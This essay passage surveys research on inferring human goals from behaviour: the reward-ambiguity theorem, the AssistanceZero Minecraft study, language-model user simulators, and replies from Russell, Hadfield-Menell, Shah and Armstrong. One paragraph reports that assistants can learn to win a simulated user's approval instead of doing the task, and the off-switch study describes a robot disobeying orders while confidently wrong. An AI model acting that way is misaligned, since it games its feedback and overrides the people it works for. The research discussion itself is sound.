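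This is good evidence that better human models are worth having. It doesn't weaken the theorem, because the paper assumes that a robot with the correct model could identify the reward from the data, and so sets aside the ambiguity the theorem describes. D compares the model with the person at the true reward parameter, so nobody can calculate it without knowing what the person wants. The researchers could calculate it in Lunar Lander because they knew where the pad was. Elsewhere, a designer can't safely infer from better predictions that D has fallen, because the maze experiment shows that predictions can improve while the inferred rewards become useless.

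### Building houses in Minecraft

The largest test of an assistance game so far is AssistanceZero, by Laidlaw and colleagues. A human and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the human can see the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

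The assistant extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. In an assistance game, the reward and the human's next move are unknown to the assistant, so Laidlaw and colleagues train the network to predict both. The human model is crucial because the assistant learns by playing the game with it.

The researchers compared eight human models. Two used reinforcement learning to pursue the goal efficiently, and one of these approximated Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated recorded players. The other three combined imitation with planning to choose humanlike actions that also made progress towards the goal. The recordings covered 18 building sessions by five people, who worked alone in nine sessions and had an experienced player as assistant in the other nine.

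The table compares four of the models with real players working alone. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts the players' actions, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Best imitation model | 1.89 | 41% |
| Best imitation model with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

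If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, spreading the probability evenly over the game's more than 20,000 actions would score about 10. The near-Boltzmann model is therefore worse than uniform guessing, because it assigns high probability to efficient moves that real players don't make. The pure imitation model predicts single actions best, but its small errors accumulate and it builds much more slowly than people do. Adding planning makes each prediction slightly worse but the overall pace much more realistic.

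Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the two reinforcement-learning models did worst, and those trained with imitation and planning generally did best. This is evidence against assuming that people are rational or Boltzmann-rational, although all the partners in this comparison were simulated.

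The researchers chose the assistant trained on the best combination of imitation and planning. Working with that same simulated human, it built about 26% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the human placed or removed from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate the expert human helper reduced that number only to 241.

Sixteen real people then built houses alone and with different assistants. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections, such as by removing similar blocks after they had removed one or two misplaced ones.

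So a robot can learn a useful human model from a few hours of real behaviour, but it could do so here because the researchers already knew the reward. The players in the recordings saw a transparent blueprint of the target house and were told to build it quickly and efficiently. The data therefore paired each player's behaviour with a known goal, which is the first of the two assumptions Shah and colleagues use to get around the impossibility result. The planning component adds a version of the second, that people make reasonable progress towards what they want.

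These assumptions are easy to accept in a building game, but they still determine what counts as a mistake. If a player added a chimney that wasn't in the blueprint because they liked chimneys, the human model would learn that people sometimes misplace blocks. Researchers can't give someone a blueprint of what that person wants from their career or their government, so they can't collect data this way for such goals.

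### Language models as simulated users

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train a chatbot through an assistance game. One language model would play a person with a written task, and a second would judge whether the assistant had completed it. Researchers have since built similar systems. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), for example, a language model writes an intent for each conversation, and an assistant learns by talking to a simulated user who has that intent. As in Minecraft, the designers fix the goal first and generate the behaviour from it.

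*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines a "conversational assistance game", in which θ is a description of the user's intent in ordinary language. Its assistant, REVOIR, keeps a short list of guesses about the intent and has a language model score how well each fits the conversation. Before asking a question, REVOIR simulates the answers the user might give and estimates how much they would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time.

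In a simulated kitchen where users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of them when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%.

REVOIR's human model is a language model that is given a possible intent and told to respond as a person would. Its assumptions about how people act on their wants presumably come from its training on human writing, in which people often explain what they wanted and where they went wrong. That writing may be a rich source of normative assumptions, but nobody has stated them explicitly, so they are harder to inspect than a value of β.

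The tests provide little evidence about whether those assumptions are right. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deliberately gave the assistant a user model that differed from the simulator it faced, and they report that it coped with an inattentive simulated user. But the simulator answers according to the intent it is given, so the tests don't show how the assistant would handle people who misunderstand what they want. The researchers leave tests with real users to future work.

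*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users also often agree with an assistant's mistakes, and that an assistant can learn to exploit this by seeking the simulator's approval instead of completing the task. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of how the choice of simulator affects an assistant's ability to work with humans.

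## Replies from CHAI researchers and the case for narrow value learning

Researchers from CHAI have mostly accepted that a machine needs some assumption about how people act on what they want. They disagree with Armstrong, and with one another, about how much that assumption must contain and whether designers can get it right. There are also arguments that a machine with limited aims needs to assume much less.

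### Russell on obvious choices

Russell answered Armstrong in a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview titled *Human Compatible*, the same title as his book. He agreed that people aren't perfectly rational but said it is still possible to recover their preferences from behaviour. In his example, it is logically possible that the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game, was irrational enough to keep playing the best move he could find, and then celebrated his wins by mistake. Russell called this an old idea in philosophy, which Donald Davidson named radical interpretation.

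Russell objected that the reversed story makes the word "preference" meaningless. If a player who can checkmate in one move always resigns instead, it makes no sense to say that the player wants to win. An observer can therefore start with choices that take little calculation, such as whether to accept a lump of coal or $1,000, and work back to harder ones. This assumes that people will generally make the obvious choice when there is one, which Russell called "minimal rationality."

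That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and Russell said he didn't think he and Armstrong radically disagreed. The reversed Kasparov doesn't worry him, because people infer each other's preferences reasonably well all the time. His argument about meaning gives designers a good reason to think reversed humans very unlikely. That is enough in the paperclip example, where the robot can act on what it sees once it is about 58% sure the human is straightforward.

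Two of the degenerate explanations survive, though, because both describe a minimally rational person. A person who wants nothing has no obvious choices to get wrong, because every option is worth the same to them. A person whose only goal is to do whatever they in fact do always picks the best option.

Russell gives the example of the Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost to the program AlphaGo because he couldn't calculate the winning moves. To avoid concluding that Lee wanted to lose, the observer must also assume that he wanted the same thing in hard positions as in easy ones. A desire to win when the winning move is easy to see, and to lose when it isn't, would explain his defeat just as well. An assistance game can supply this assumption through Θ, the set of reward functions the robot considers. If each function favours winning in every position or losing in every position, one choice where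 the winning move is obvious is enough to tell them apart.

Easy choices can also mislead. Russell lists weakness of will among human failings, and it can affect choices that take no difficult calculation. When a smoker who wants to quit lights a cigarette, a robot that treats easy choices as evidence of preferences will infer that the smoker prefers to smoke. Minimal rationality allows for exceptions, but a designer still has to specify them.

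Russell thinks people's largest departure from rationality is that they choose within a hierarchy of commitments and consider only a few options at a time. Someone who didn't know Russell had agreed to an interview might wonder why he wasn't trading stocks instead. A good model of a person therefore has to include what the person was trying to do and which options they had in mind.

The same goes for requests. Russell described the Unix Consultant, an early program that helped people manage their computer files. A user who asks it for more disk space doesn't want it to delete everything, and a sensible reply is to offer to empty the trash. The request is good evidence of what the user wants only if the program has information about why people ask for disk space.

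### Hadfield-Menell on missing values

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on the CIRL and off-switch papers, is closer to Armstrong's view. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, he imagined a pattern of brain activity that reliably predicts what a person will do next. The pattern might be the anticipation of ice cream, and so part of a goal, or it might be the trigger for a tic that the person dislikes and can't stop. He said we can't tell the two apart by observation without normative assumptions.

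A robot faces a similar problem when a person gives an order that seems senseless. The person may have made a mistake, or may care about something that the robot's model leaves out, and Hadfield-Menell thinks that in some cases the robot can't tell which. He and Smitha Milli studied this in a repeated version of the off-switch game, where a person tells a robot which of ten actions to take in each round. A robot that weighed the orders against its own estimates did better than one that always obeyed, provided it knew about every feature that mattered to the person. Adding irrelevant features did little harm, because the robot learned to ignore them. But when the researchers hid enough of the relevant features, the robot could disobey in the first round and stay confidently wrong. Designers who doubt that they have found the right features should therefore make the robot defer for a long initial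 period.

Hadfield-Menell sees assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis. He said that building a current system as the solution to one wouldn't meaningfully reduce existential risk by itself, because existing methods can't track uncertainty about goals well enough. Researchers can use the games to compare ways of telling a machine what to want. A robot that learns by watching people do roughly what they want gets limited information, but it makes only a weak assumption about them, and the harm from their mistakes is bounded, at least in theory. An arbitrary code can convey far more, but if the robot decodes it wrongly, nothing limits how badly it might act.

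### Shah on speech as evidence

Rohin Shah, the lead author of the maze experiments, has called assistance games "math poetry about what we want", meaning that they describe a good outcome without explaining how to achieve it. A robot would behave well in most of the ways safety researchers hope for if it had exactly the right set of possible rewards and the right observation model (his term for the link between what people want and what they do), but nobody yet knows how to specify either.

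Shah isn't very worried about fully updated deference, because a robot with the right model would take great care before it became certain. If it had a billion years to act, it could reasonably spend a thousand of them learning one more fact about human values, even if that fact had only a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything it did. He worries more that a slightly wrong observation model might produce a slightly wrong reward function, and that a powerful machine could do great harm with it. But he doubts that a small error would lead a robot to approve of murder, given how much evidence there is that people don't want to be murdered.

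Another researcher in the same online discussion was less reassured. A robot that learns only from goal-directed behaviour has to infer how people rank distant futures from how their actions change the likelihood of those futures. The Boltzmann formula describes this link between preferences and actions badly. If a short computer program could bring about a utopia, the formula would predict that people are likely to write it today. Plausible changes to the observation model could therefore lead the robot to very different conclusions about what people want.

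Shah agreed about Boltzmann models of muscle movements but replied that a realistic model would also use what people say. A person can tell the robot, for example, that mass slavery would be terrible. He added that a robot couldn't trust everything people say and that a good observation model would take a lot of work.

He is right that speech helps. The theorem applies to speech as well as movement, so the robot still needs an assumption about when people mean what they say. But that assumption is probably much easier to specify than one that connects a person's everyday actions to their view of an ideal world.

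Shah's main reason for not working on assistance games is different. They require explicit probabilities over a huge range of reward functions, whereas he expected advanced AI to come from deep learning. Training selects a program by its behaviour on the training examples, but many programs with the same behaviour reason in different ways, and only some of them reason like a robot in an assistance game. This is much like the theorem's problem with humans, whose behaviour doesn't determine how they plan or what they want.

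### Armstrong's normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann also think the problem may be solvable. They hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards would let a machine infer the rest from enough data. Their poker example illustrates one approach, which is to examine how a decision is made. Alice calls a bet either to win money or to please her opponent Bob by losing, and they write a program for each motive. The first program calls if the cards give her a better than even chance of winning, and the second calls if Bob's behaviour suggests that her chance is worse than even. An observer could learn the motive by reading the program, but only if they knew what its variables stood for. The variables in a brain aren't labelled, which is also the difficulty with Hadfield-Menell's ice cream and tic.

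Armstrong and Mindermann add that in practice one could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, which is Russell's method of looking for an easy choice. They accept that this method works between people, who already make many normative assumptions about each other.

Armstrong sets out a fuller programme in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He proposes to define preferences by what people think rather than by what they do or say. When someone imagines going to a film with a friend and judges this better than going alone, that judgement is a "partial preference", which covers a tiny part of the world and takes the rest for granted. A machine would collect such judgements and combine them, using default rules wherever the person has no view on how to combine them. For instance, it would add together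 preferences about the world, but would more carefully balance people's preferences about their own identity, which are more fragile.

This gives the robot a much richer assumption than minimal rationality. It handles the smoker better, since a smoker who lights a cigarette may be thinking it would be better not to. But it depends on reading people's mental models, which nobody can yet do reliably, and the default rules are themselves normative assumptions. Armstrong also says that people have no preferences about many situations they have never considered. In those cases the machine would be extending their values rather than discovering them.

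### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano described much the same difficulty in 2015, two years before the theorem. He posed the problem of finding any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any possible sequence of observations. He called this the easy goal inference problem, because it removes every practical obstacle, and argued that it was still wide open.

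Christiano's argument concerns machines that are meant to do better than people. A perfectly accurate model of a person can only reproduce what the person would do. To improve on that, the machine needs to know which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes, and it can't learn this by predicting the behaviour more accurately. Christiano doubted that a model of human error would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He also doubted that studying the brain would reveal a natural answer. He wrote that if the brain is optimising anything, it is most likely reproductive success, which isn't what anyone wants the machine to pursue.

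He thought simple error models were good enough in narrow domains where people behave roughly rationally. They might work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

### What "narrow" means

The alternative to solving this problem in full is to aim for a narrower kind of value learning. Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) describes the full version as learning a utility function that captures what people care about, so that a machine maximising it could do better for them than they could themselves. Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* (2019) defines the narrow version as producing the behaviour people want within some domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. Domains range from very narrow, such as learning what someone likes to eat, to very broad, such as helping them achieve their life goals.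 A system that behaved well in every possible situation would amount to ambitious value learning in practice.

Christiano uses "narrow" differently, to mean learning people's instrumental goals, which they pursue as a means to other ends. These include gaining resources, understanding the world better and staying in control of their AI systems. A machine that reliably served these goals might never need to learn what people ultimately value, because people could work that out later with its help. Christiano thought this approach could achieve more than it first appears to, though he wasn't sure that anything short of ambitious value learning would be enough in the end.

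### What a small domain protects against

Neither kind of narrowness removes the ambiguity. The theorem holds for any set of states and actions, including a single choice between coffee and tea. Even in Shah's small mazes, the method that started with no normative assumption recovered almost none of the reward. Instrumental goals have the same problem, since a person who saves money might want to be poor but choose actions that work against that goal.

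The theorem doesn't affect pure imitation, because a machine that copies what a person does has no need to separate wants from errors. However, it copies the errors too and can't outperform the person. A machine that learns from people's judgements of its behaviour can do better, because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't do themselves. But it then has to assume something about how their judgements relate to what they want.

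A small domain limits the damage because the regret that the theorem allows is a share of the worst possible loss, which for a robot that only makes drinks is a bad drink.

Narrow value learning also makes the assumptions easier to supply. Hadfield-Menell's example in the AXRP interview is a robot that designs computer chips. Its designers might begin with ten measures of performance that users probably care about. The robot would then learn about those and ignore users' other values, because they wouldn't help it do its job. AssistanceZero had a similar advantage, since its only possible goals were houses on a small grid.

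Designers can also test a finished chip. Their verdict is still human behaviour, but judging whether a chip runs fast enough is close to the kind of obvious choice Russell relies on. The best argument for narrow learning seems to be that, although it still needs a normative assumption, that assumption is more likely to be true and easier to correct.

### Acting more widely

Designers can easily overestimate how narrow a task is. Hadfield-Menell warned that even a chip's design could involve environmental questions if people used it to mine cryptocurrency. Recommender systems are a clearer case. He pointed out that even the seemingly limited job of choosing posts or videos is guided by how much people engage with a site and not how much they regret it. Russell goes further and thinks that building only specialised tools would provide no safety. Tools such as household robots have to perceive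 and act in the world, and work on narrow tasks can produce general methods. Research on reading handwritten cheques, for example, led to the convolutional networks that later transformed image recognition.

Inverse reward design, a method Hadfield-Menell developed with Russell and others, deals with machines that leave the domain their designers had in mind. Suppose designers write a reward function for a robot that crosses a park with dirt paths, grass and pots of gold, and someone then sends the robot to Hawaii, where it encounters lava. The designers never had to consider lava, so the value their reward function gives it is poor evidence of what they want, and the robot should be very uncertain about how good or bad they would consider lava.

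Uncertainty alone may not keep the robot out of the lava, because lava might turn out to be good as well as bad. The designers can make the robot cautious by having it plan for the worst plausible reward function. But the Boltzmann model predicts the same behavior when a constant is added everywhere to a reward function, so the designers can't compare the worst cases until they choose a point at which all the reward functions agree. That choice determines what the robot does when it is unsure, and the robot can't learn it from the data.

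Instrumental goals also have limits, because they depend on circumstances. People want dollars for what they can buy, and would stop wanting them if the currency collapsed. In an online discussion with Shah, another researcher argued that a machine can't value resources correctly in a new situation without some idea of what those resources are ultimately for. Shah largely agreed. He expected a narrow learner to know some basic facts about people's ultimate values, such as that they don't want to die, without being able to turn those facts into a function to maximise.

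Armstrong responds to the narrow approach by arguing that a powerful machine can't do even a limited task safely without understanding human values. He considers a test proposed by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical at the cellular level, on a plate without causing a catastrophe. An AI that could do this would affect the world in countless ways and would have to know which effects matter. For example, it might shift the Earth's balance slightly, altering the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass moved, that effect is far larger than killing everyone. Armstrong has since worked on this problem under the name "concept extrapolation", which AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) explains as extending concepts sensibly to different situations.

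Shah replied in 2021 that a machine needs some knowledge of human values but not all of it. A well-meaning assistant facing an unfamiliar decision would explain the options and ask, and a machine could do the same. This seems right for most decisions but works less well when a person's goals conflict. Another participant asked what the machine should do if someone asked for help becoming permanently more faithful to a religion. Shah thought it could warn them of the risks and then help, and that little would be lost if only a few people did this. But the person might later have wanted to reconsider, and we can't tell from the request alone whether it reflects their values or is a mistake.

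AI companies already make assumptions of this kind. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to follow instructions within set limits and to consider the intent behind them. This treats instructions as good evidence of what people want, which is a normative assumption about the human planner. The assumption is reasonable for someone who wants a bug fixed, but it gives less guidance about the religious user, even though that user's instruction is clear.
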